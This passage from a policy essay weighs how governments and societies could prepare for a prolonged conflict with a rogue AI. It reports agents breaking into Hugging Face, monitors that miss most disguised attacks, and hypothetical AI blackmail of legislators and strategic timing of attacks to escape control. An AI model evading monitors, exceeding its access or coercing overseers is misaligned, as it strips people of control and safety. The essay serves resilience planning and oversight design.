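Educating Congress could help, since frightened lawmakers who don't understand AI might pass a bad law in a hurry. The companies also have an obvious interest in the content of the law. Curi describes no plans to help people who have lost their water supply, and the story mostly portrays the public as angry.

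Some companies have helped with defence. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models' hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, 2026). In August, both companies signed an open letter with more than 100 others, warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on places such as hospitals and water plants (beSpacific, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

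Companies are also building ways to stop their own systems in an emergency. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

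Anthropic tested its own monitoring by running each of 40 simulated attacks past the monitor ten times. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. The attacks were designed to be hard to detect, but a capable rogue AI would also try to avoid detection. Even a perfect monitor would help only in the first minutes or hours, while the AI was still on the company's machines.

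### When does an incident become an emergency?

In a July 2025 study of loss-of-control emergencies, RAND found that AI companies' safety frameworks take different approaches to escalation and that nobody has set clear thresholds for an emergency response. RAND recommends that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider requiring incident reports.

Two American states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. *The Loss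 of Control Playbook* lists California's law and a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal among recent legal frameworks that address loss of control.

California's SB 53 defines loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't count, though the law also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer. The deadlines are also long for a fast-moving attack. In RAND's scenario, the agents had spread around the world within a week. Ordinary people do have a role under SB 53, because the Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public. But a report only starts a response, and neither law covers how a state should keep functioning if the response fails.

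National plans are vaguer. China's emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In the United States, researchers have called for federal preparation since at least *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which used loss of control as one of three test cases. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that because the scenarios are so uncertain, the government should concentrate on informing policymakers and responding fast. Speed is the right priority for the first week, but a conflict that lasts for months also requires stockpiles and trained crews.

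In Britain, Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the government's AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. When an MP asked about preparedness the following month, the minister cited research in a written answer, including up to £27 million for alignment work. That funding may make a conflict less likely, but it would not help during one.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has been more critical. In a September 2025 report, quoted by Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, it warned that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and relied heavily on AI companies' voluntary commitments. The think tank published a further study, *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*, in February 2026. In March, the AI minister said that the country's AI testing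 body needed no new legal powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong (Hersey, 2026). Parliament would then have to meet and agree on a law during an attack.

UK Government (2026), a progress report on the British government's resilience plan, calls for a culture of preparation for emergencies in general, "shared by every household". It also describes a coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the country's main law on emergencies. The review would be a good opportunity to plan for a long conflict with misaligned AI.

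### Laws to switch AI off

In July 2026 two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill to let the US government shut down rogue AI models in an emergency (Scroxton, 2026, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*). Curi reports that the idea also has some support from industry, but that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems.

Their doubts are partly about hardware. Axios points out that a company can turn off a server, but strong AI systems run on many computers at once. People can also download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, where the developer can't stop them. A 2024 proposal would build an off switch into the hardware. AI chips would need a valid licence to keep working, so a government could cut off an AI's computing power by withholding the licence. But every country able to make the most advanced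 chips would have to agree, and older chips would keep running without a licence.

British MPs proposed a similar power in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, which would have let ministers acquire "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the intended trigger as a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. The government rejected the idea on 11 September 2026, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

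That is a reasonable objection to banning a foreign chatbot, but a weaker one to shutting down a rogue AI that is running in a British data centre. Closing the data centre would take away some of the AI's computers, even if it was also running elsewhere. If every country waited for a switch that worked worldwide, the AI would keep all its computers.

The government has also looked at narrower powers. A week before the government rejected the kill switch, Howse (2026) reported that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment that would help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) criticises what appears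 to be the same amendment for giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

In June 2026 the United States government, which had no kill switch law, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model that customers were already using. The law firm Spencer Fane complains in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* that the customers had no warning and that there was no formal process. The episode suggests that a government in a hurry will find some other law to use, and that acting under that law may come without the usual checks.

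All of these measures are for the start of a crisis. If the crisis lasted, someone would also have to decide whether to keep a data centre closed for a second year, and what would happen to any hospital that used it.

### Emergency powers that last for years

In a long conflict, governments might need powers to close data centres, ration electricity, direct workers and perhaps detain people who help the AI. Governments often keep emergency powers for longer than they intended. Britain introduced wartime identity cards in 1939 and kept them until 1952. In 1950 a motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused to show his card to a policeman, and the judges who heard the case criticised the use of a wartime law for everyday policing. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later.

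Countries differ in who controls these powers:

| Power | Who starts it | Who must approve it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers | Parliament, within seven days of receiving the regulations | After 30 days, but ministers can make new regulations |
| US National Emergencies Act | The president | Nobody | After a year, unless the president renews it |
| French state of emergency | The cabinet | Parliament, if it lasts more than 12 days | On a date set by parliament |
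| Ukrainian martial law | The president | Parliament, within two days | On a set date, usually after 90 days, unless parliament extends it |

A time limit doesn't guarantee that emergency powers will end. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Within weeks, the authorities used it to confine 24 climate activists to their homes during a United Nations conference. Parliament extended the emergency six times, so it lasted almost two years, and then wrote several of the powers into ordinary law. In the United States, Congress voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities to override him.

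A conflict with a rogue AI would make these problems worse. Since a dormant copy might survive, a government could honestly claim indefinitely that the threat remained. A law that granted powers "until the danger has passed" might therefore make them permanent. It would be safer for the powers to expire on a set date and for each extension to require a new vote.

Emergency powers could also become harder to renew over time. South Africa's constitution lets a simple majority of its National Assembly extend a state of emergency the first time, for up to three months, but requires 60% after that. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that the required majority should keep rising, to 80%, which would stop a government from relying on its own party indefinitely. But in a chamber of 100 members, 21 could then end the powers while the attack continued, so a rogue AI would need to deceive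 or blackmail only 21 members, compared with 41 under a 60% rule. Different powers could also have different limits, so that an order to keep a data centre closed lasted longer than an order to detain someone.

Elections are the final check on a government, and a long conflict could suspend them too. Britain postponed its general election one year at a time from 1940 to 1945, and Ukrainian law forbids national elections under martial law. Officials fighting a rogue AI could cite forged messages and hacked voter lists as reasons to delay an election. Those dangers would be real, but a government losing support would also welcome a reason to delay. Using paper ballots and counting them by hand would remove some of the justification.

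Secrecy makes review harder. When MPs debated the British cyber security bill in February 2026, they asked how Parliament would check orders that ministers issue to companies on national security grounds. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), ministers intend to publish copies to Parliament by default. When they can't, they might let members read an order in a private room, or brief individual shadow ministers. Some secrecy would be justified against an adversary that can read anything made public. But an opposition politician who learns of an abuse in a private briefing may not be free to tell anyone, so courts or a committee would need the power to cancel the order.

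In *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, Mason argues from British history that a government can't improvise such arrangements. From 1911, officials kept updating a "War Book" that set out what each department would do if war came. The 1939 edition depended on nearly three decades of earlier versions and on existing emergency powers. Even so, the memoirs of Ronald Wells, a civil servant who helped prepare it, cast doubt on the assumption that officials who had never seen the book could simply put it into effect. Mason told the University of Exeter that democracies must design their wartime powers in peacetime, as openly as possible, so that people accept them. He also wants new powers to defend citizens against disinformation, but a government would find these the easiest to turn on its critics.

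## Which investments would matter most, and could they backfire?

Mason's advice to design wartime powers in peacetime applies to supplies and training too, because nobody can fill a grain store or train pump crews in the first week of an attack. The best investments for a long conflict are probably those that let people run water, power and food supplies by hand. They would help in most forms of conflict, and in storms and blackouts even if no conflict came. But they would do nothing against a sudden catastrophe, and they might make governments and AI companies slightly more willing to take risks. Nobody has tried any of these measures against a rogue AI, so the evidence comes from floods, roads, banks and the Cold War.

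### Four tests for an investment

Planners can't know what form a conflict would take. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns that capabilities governments build for one scenario rarely work well in others, and that even the most likely scenario probably won't happen as predicted. Official risk lists are of limited help. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years.

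A measure that helps a little in many forms of conflict can be a better investment than one that helps a lot in only one. As a hypothetical example, suppose four forms of conflict are equally likely. A measure that saves 400 lives in one form and none in the others would save 100 lives on average, which is fewer than a measure that saves 150 in every form.

Four questions can help to sort the candidates:

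- Does the measure help in several forms of conflict?
- Does it work without networks or AI?
- Is it hard for an adversary to turn to its own use?
- Does it pay off in ordinary disasters?

An investment is more useful if it works without networks, because people might cut them on purpose to contain the AI. Planners can easily overlook whether the AI could use the investment too. For example, a hidden data centre with its own power station would be hard for an enemy to bomb, but also hard for its own government to shut down if a rogue AI took it over. Investments should also have everyday uses, because the conflict may never happen and voters are less likely to abandon something they already use.

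*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds that most measures of this kind work even if nobody knows who or what caused the damage. In RAND's crisis exercises, players have often held back because they were unsure of the culprit.

The table gives answers for seven candidates. They are judgements, not measurements.

| Investment | Several forms of conflict? | Without networks or AI? | Hard for an adversary to use? | Ordinary disasters? | Cost |
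|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual fallback for power and water | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though the AI could use restored power too | Yes | Extra staff, drills and equipment |
| Food stocks | Yes | Yes, with paper records | Mostly, though armed groups could seize them | Yes | About $14 a person for 90 days of grain, before storage |
| Trusted channels | Yes | Radio and sirens do, phone alerts don't | Only with a separate backup | Yes | Low for radio and call-back rules |
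| Local groups | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though the AI's helpers could join | Yes | Mainly training and staff time |
| Household supplies | Most | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few hundred pounds a household |
| Defensive AI | Yes, while people can trust it | No | No | Some, such as fraud | Varies widely |
| Remote refuges | Few | Yes, if self-sufficient | Mostly | Rarely | Over $250,000 a person in one private bunker |

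### What to buy first

The measures depend on one another, so it would be a mistake to rank them by adding up the answers. A city with 90 days of grain but three days of fuel for its pumps is prepared for only three days. Extra money should usually go to whatever would run out first.

Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. Grain is also cheap. At an assumed price of $250 a tonne, the 54,000 tonnes needed to feed a city of one million for 90 days would cost $13.5 million, though storage, milling and regular replacement would add to the cost. But in most cities the water supply would fail before food ran out, and in a cold country heating might too. Gruetzemacher notes that gas supplies could be particularly vulnerable in midwinter.

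Governments should also buy food slowly. Between late 2007 and spring 2008, the world price of rice roughly tripled, partly because some governments banned exports and others rushed to buy. A rich country that filled its warehouses in a few weeks could leave people in poorer countries hungry before any attack.

The cost of manual fallback is harder to estimate. Jackson says that systems people can run without AI may cost more to operate, and that keeping them alongside automated ones adds to the expense. But failures are expensive too. Jackson cites estimates that the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost American firms more than $5 billion, and about $13 billion worldwide.

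Companies may underinvest in fallback even when it would be worth the money. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers worried that a firm would see little point in protecting itself if an unprotected supplier could bring it down anyway. Suppose protection costs a firm £10 million and prevents £15 million of expected losses if its suppliers are also protected, but only £8 million if they aren't. Each firm should then invest only if it expects the others to do so. Industry agreements or a legal requirement could solve this.

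Jackson also recommends equipping data centres so that operators can stop one customer's AI without switching off everyone else's. Operators can't easily do this today because it is hard to tell which customer's system is causing trouble. A selective switch would make containment much less disruptive for the hospitals and banks that share the data centre. It would need testing against AI systems that try to disguise themselves, for example as a hospital's booking system.

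According to Smith and colleagues, the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise prioritized having a detailed response plan before the crisis. A written plan costs so little that it hardly competes with other investments.

Defensive AI does badly on two of the four tests, but it may be the only defence fast enough to stop some attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the balance between offensive and defensive AI is uncertain, and that current efforts to build resilience to AI are uneven and largely untested. People could avoid the problem by using AI for work that lasts after they switch it off. For example, AI could find flaws in the software that controls a water plant, and engineers could check and install the repairs years before any conflict.

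### Supplies at home and refuges far away

The case for household preparation is mostly about cost. Ben_Norman (2026), in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, recommends three things:

- a reusable respirator, for about £20 to £40, that fits properly
- better online security, including a way for relatives to check one another's identity
- enough food, water, medicine and other essentials for one or two weeks

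Norman would spend about a week and a few hundred pounds on all this, then go back to helping prevent disasters. The advice is for what Norman calls "messy middle" scenarios, such as a rogue AI that causes havoc online before people contain it. Norman thinks even the most luxurious bunker would not help if misaligned AI was trying to kill everyone and could.

In *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), retired US Army officer George Franco argues that the government should encourage households to buy generators, solar panels and wall batteries, and to keep cash. He warns that an AI attack might leave no region free to send help. He also calls for local stockpiles and volunteer training, which would help people who can't afford a battery.

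Household supplies cost much more than bulk grain. If a city of one million people has about 417,000 households and each spends £300, the total is £125 million, roughly twelve times the cost of the 90-day grain stock. The household kits would last only a week or two, but they would already be in people's homes and would include medicine and torches as well as food. If 40% of residents could feed themselves for two weeks, the city could keep 12 of its 30 daily lorryloads of grain in storage during that time. Families that had built up their supplies over several months would also have less reason to panic-buy.

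Remote refuges have a different aim, which is to keep some people alive if everyone else dies. They can protect people from disease. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the naval governor of American Samoa enforced a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of the disease. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where officials let an infected ship dock, about a fifth of the population died.

A modern island is harder to isolate, because it usually imports fuel and medicine and has network cables that an AI could use. Purpose-built bunkers are expensive. The Survival Condo, a private refuge in a former missile silo in Kansas, cost nearly $20 million and has room for about 75 people. The same sum would buy 90 days of grain for almost 1.5 million people. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that new refuges would add little in most scenarios, partly because submarine crews, isolated peoples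 and government shelters already exist. A refuge might still be worth its cost to someone mainly concerned about extinction, but it would not keep a country's hospitals open during a long conflict.

### Strategists with different enemies in mind

The main proposals for resilience differ largely because their authors fear different things. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) focuses on an all-out race between rival states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It warns that the race could cause a war if each country believes the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, it proposes spending to make America's AI industry harder to disrupt and to counter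 the AI-enabled forces of America's adversaries. The strategy is not meant to win the race or to slow it.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* focuses on making society as a whole more resilient. Mazarr proposes this as an alternative to "mutual assured AI malfunction", a 2025 idea in which great powers deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. Mazarr objects that nobody could be sure when a rival had come too close, so both sides would be permanently ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr argues that countries should instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects and prepare to absorb whatever goes wrong. These preparations would include better protection for infrastructure, public training, disaster recovery and practice at running services in a degraded state. Most of them would be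 equally useful against a rogue AI.

One part of this agenda could also protect a rogue AI, however. Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the AI industry so that no rival could destroy them. If governments build data centres to survive an enemy attack, they should make sure their own officials can still cut the power to each one by hand.

The "pentathlon" in the title of Jackson's paper is a set of five races, in which countries compete to develop AGI, adopt AI across the economy, dominate the world market for AI and use it for military power, while trying to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Jackson is mainly concerned with accidents. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are so tightly linked that problems spread before anyone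 understands them. Jackson expects AI to make such accidents more common, so a country that copes with them well could overtake one that developed advanced AI first.

Jackson's argument that resilience gives a country an advantage over its rivals is strong only if AI does nearly as much harm as good, or more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings a leading country benefits of 100 a year and harm of 95, for a net gain of 5. A rival starts two years later but suffers 5% less harm, so it gains 9.75 a year, and its total gain catches up with the leader's about four years after the leader started. If the harm is only 20 a year, the leader gains 80 and the rival 81, and catching up takes 162 years.

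Jackson deliberately sets aside the most extreme scenarios, and a misaligned AI could adapt to get round a defence, which an accident can't do. Still, the recommended fallbacks would be useful in a long conflict, and so would the advice to leave some slack between connected systems so that people have time to notice trouble.

Buterin's main fear in *My response to AI 2027* is that a single AI gets far ahead of everything else. Buterin wants defences that "armor the sheep", protecting potential victims instead of hunting down every attacker. This means clean air in buildings, secure hardware, and AI that runs on people's own devices and is loyal to them. One early example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams on the user's phone. Hunting down every attacker would require a powerful central authority to watch everyone, and Buterin argues that a strong AI could take over such a system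 and use it to attack.

This leads Buterin to favour spreading AI capabilities widely, but not speeding up the most advanced ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that models anyone can download make misuse easier and expose critical systems to new threats. Wide access would let more towns and companies defend themselves with their own AI, but it would also create more copies that could go wrong where no developer can stop them. Buterin's preference makes most sense if the main danger is one dominant AI. It is riskier if the main danger is thousands of weaker ones, as in Ånestrand's timeline of self-copying agents.

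### Could a superior AI defeat any preparation?

In *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it*, an online discussion of whether people worried about AI should become "preppers", one reply argues that preparation is nearly always pointless because AI will probably turn out to be either not very dangerous or deadly whatever people do. If AI is slow enough to allow an outcome between these, the reply adds, there will be plenty of time to prepare later.

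The reply is right that some AI systems could be too strong for any stockpile. But the argument for preparing depends on systems that are dangerous yet could be withstood with preparation, so the disagreement is about how likely those are. Waiting is also risky, because crews need years of practice and a country that hasn't kept its manual valves can't replace them all in a month.

Gruetzemacher argues that preparation could even shrink the number of hopeless cases. People wouldn't have to outwit a superintelligence if they could design systems around physical and mathematical limits that it can't escape. For example, robots could need regular permission from a system under human control, with the check built into their hardware so that software couldn't remove it. Power stations could have shutdown controls that work only by hand, and restarting the stations might require two people on site.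 An AI would then have to use less certain methods, such as persuading people to help.

This idea is promising but largely unproven. Gruetzemacher assumes that systems which are secure today would remain secure against a much more capable AI, and says that experts would need to identify every route to a hopeless situation. The permission system could also fail when people needed it. If a conflict cut the link that renewed the robots' permission, robots repairing power lines for people would stop too. Anyone who stole the keys could command every robot that relied on them. Separate regional systems would be safer than a single national one.

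### Controls that outlast the danger

Some investments give officials new power over people, which the officials may be reluctant to give up. Gruetzemacher warns that a recovery that restored services but concentrated power would be inadequate, because it could prevent a society from changing course later. A grain store creates much less of this risk than a permanent order controlling who may use a network.

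Franco wants people who work with the most dangerous AI tools to undergo background checks and psychological screening, followed by continuous monitoring for problems such as bankruptcy or arrest. That may be reasonable for a few hundred people with access to a model that can cause catastrophic damage. Extending it to ordinary users would create a large surveillance system. It would also produce a list of the people easiest to blackmail, and a rogue AI would have a strong reason to steal it.

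Jackson suggests a way for the public to report misbehaving AI, modelled on the American "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism. Reports could reveal attacks that no single company would notice. But Jackson admits that information from the original campaign had limited accuracy. Reporting could also worsen divisions in a town where people already suspected their neighbours of helping an AI. It would be safer to ask people to report what an AI did rather than whom they distrust.

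### Would preparation deter an AI or provoke it?

If people threaten to shut down the power grid to stop an AI, the threat is hard to believe when everyone knows the shutdown would kill millions. Gruetzemacher argues that resilience makes such threats credible and takeover plans less certain to succeed, which should discourage an AI from attacking. A modest improvement could be enough to deter it. In an invented example, an AI would gain 100 from victory and lose 20 from defeat. With a 20% chance of winning, its expected gain is 20 − 16 = 4, so it attacks. If preparations reduce that chance to 15%, its expected gain is 15 − 17 = −2, so it doesn't. However, an AI that expects its developer to delete it anyway may have nothing to lose from defeat.

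Preparation could also make an AI attack sooner. Take again the AI with a 1% chance of winning today. Its chance would rise to 10% next year, but it has a 50% risk of being replaced before then, so waiting gives it a 5% chance and it waits. If a government then announces defences that will cut next year's 10% to 1.5%, waiting would give it only a 0.75% chance, so it attacks at once.

The AI's chance of winning would fall from 5% to 1%, but it would be certain to attack, when people might otherwise have replaced it without an attack. Even a failed attack could begin a long conflict. Governments could reduce this danger by bringing each measure into use as soon as it was ready, so that no announced date marked the AI's last good chance to win. Secrecy wouldn't remove the danger entirely, because defences can't deter an AI that doesn't know about them.

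Rival states might also misread the preparations. Mazarr considers resilience much less provocative than threats of sabotage, which is surely true of protecting water pumps, but hardened data centres are more ambiguous. A rival might conclude that their owner planned to race ahead with AI and survive the consequences. There was a similar worry during the Cold War that civil defence made nuclear threats more believable.

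### Does preparation take money from prevention?

Most advocates of preparation say it should supplement prevention. *Beyond the Binary* says it must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern AI, and that preparing is not a concession to failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls plans for incidents and resilience necessary, particularly when prevention is difficult. These statements don't settle how a finance minister should divide a fixed budget between prevention and preparation.

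The minister would need estimates like the invented ones in this example. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a sudden catastrophe, a separate 2% chance of a long conflict, and a 50% chance that people lose a long conflict if one occurs. The total risk of losing is 3% + (0.5 × 2%) = 4%. If resilience cuts the chance of losing a long conflict from 50% to 45%, the total falls to 3% + (0.45 × 2%) = 3.9%.

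Prevention could achieve the same result by making both dangers 2.5% less likely, since 97.5% of 4% is 3.9%. If that were cheaper, prevention would be the better use of the next pound. Nobody can estimate either cost with confidence. The example also leaves out the value of resilience in floods and ordinary blackouts, and the suffering resilience could prevent in a conflict that people would have won anyway.

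Grain stores and safety research compete for money but rarely for people. A shortage of skilled researchers can hold back alignment work, but few of those researchers would otherwise be building grain stores or maintaining pumps. Competition for political attention is more serious, because a parliament may have time to pass only one AI law in a year.

### Would protection make people careless?

Moral hazard, the extra risk-taking that protection can encourage, is a harder problem. In the same example, resilience lowers the total risk from 4% to 3.9%. The total would return to 4% if complacency made both dangers about 2.6% more likely. That would raise the chance of a sudden catastrophe only from 3% to about 3.08%, and the chance of a long conflict from 2% to about 2.05%, changes too small for anyone to measure.

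If long conflict were the only danger, resilience would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.9%, and complacency would have to raise that risk by about 11% in relative terms to cancel the gain. When sudden catastrophe is also possible, a much smaller rise would cancel it, because complacency increases both dangers and resilience reduces only the first. It would take more complacency to cancel the gain from a stronger programme. If resilience cut losses in long conflicts from 50% to 25%, the total risk would fall to 3.5%, and both dangers would have to rise by about 14% to cancel the gain.

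Whether protection makes people careless varies by field. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled the benefit. But in a 2003 study of seat belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts saved lives, and found no significant evidence that wearing them made drivers more reckless. Paul Hudson and colleagues reported in 2017 that German and American households with disaster insurance were generally no less careful than those without it.

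The evidence is more worrying for levees and deposit insurance. Meng Ding and colleagues found in 2023 that after Americans built levees, towns expanded faster on the protected floodplains than in the surrounding counties. A levee can then prevent many small floods but leave more people in the path of a large one. In a 2002 study of 61 countries, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache found that formal deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where regulation was weak. Insured depositors have less reason to check what their bank is doing. These are correlations, and countries with fragile banks may have been more likely to insure deposits.

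A driver who crashes is likely to get hurt, but an AI company, like a bank, could keep the profits from taking risks while other people suffered most of the damage. Unlike deposit insurance, which repays a failed bank's customers, a food reserve doesn't pay the company's debts. Such preparations are more likely to affect voters and ministers, who might press the company less if they thought hospitals could cope.

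Research on AI races gives mixed evidence on whether resilience would encourage racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can race forever when the risk is low, but they don't race when it is high. If resilience made a disaster seem less severe, it might encourage racing. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the faster, unsafe option even when the risk to themselves could be as high as 90%. If developers behave like that, a slightly better-prepared public would hardly change their decisions. However, the participants were playing a game, so people running companies may behave differently.

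Some supporters of resilience openly hope it will help countries race. Jackson, for example, lists support for "national racing to increasingly advanced AI capability" among the advantages of preparing. To anyone who fears a sudden catastrophe, this hope is the strongest reason to worry about moral hazard.

Governments can limit the problem by protecting the public without protecting the developers. A company should still have to pay for the damage its AI does, even if stored food and manual pumps kept that damage small. Governments should be more cautious about supporting insurers. After the attacks of 2001, the United States agreed to share the largest terrorism losses with insurance companies, and Jackson suggests that similar arrangements could be relevant to AI. Such support would resemble deposit insurance more than a grain store does, so developers that benefit from it should have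 to meet strict safety conditions.

Preparation might also make people more careful. *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* says that people doubt warnings about AI because those giving them carry on as normal, and that preparing would be an honest sign of concern. It also raises the worry that preparing would make them look like cranks. A government leaflet would have less of that problem. It could tell households to keep two weeks of food, and add that no amount of food would help against an AI strong enough to win at once.
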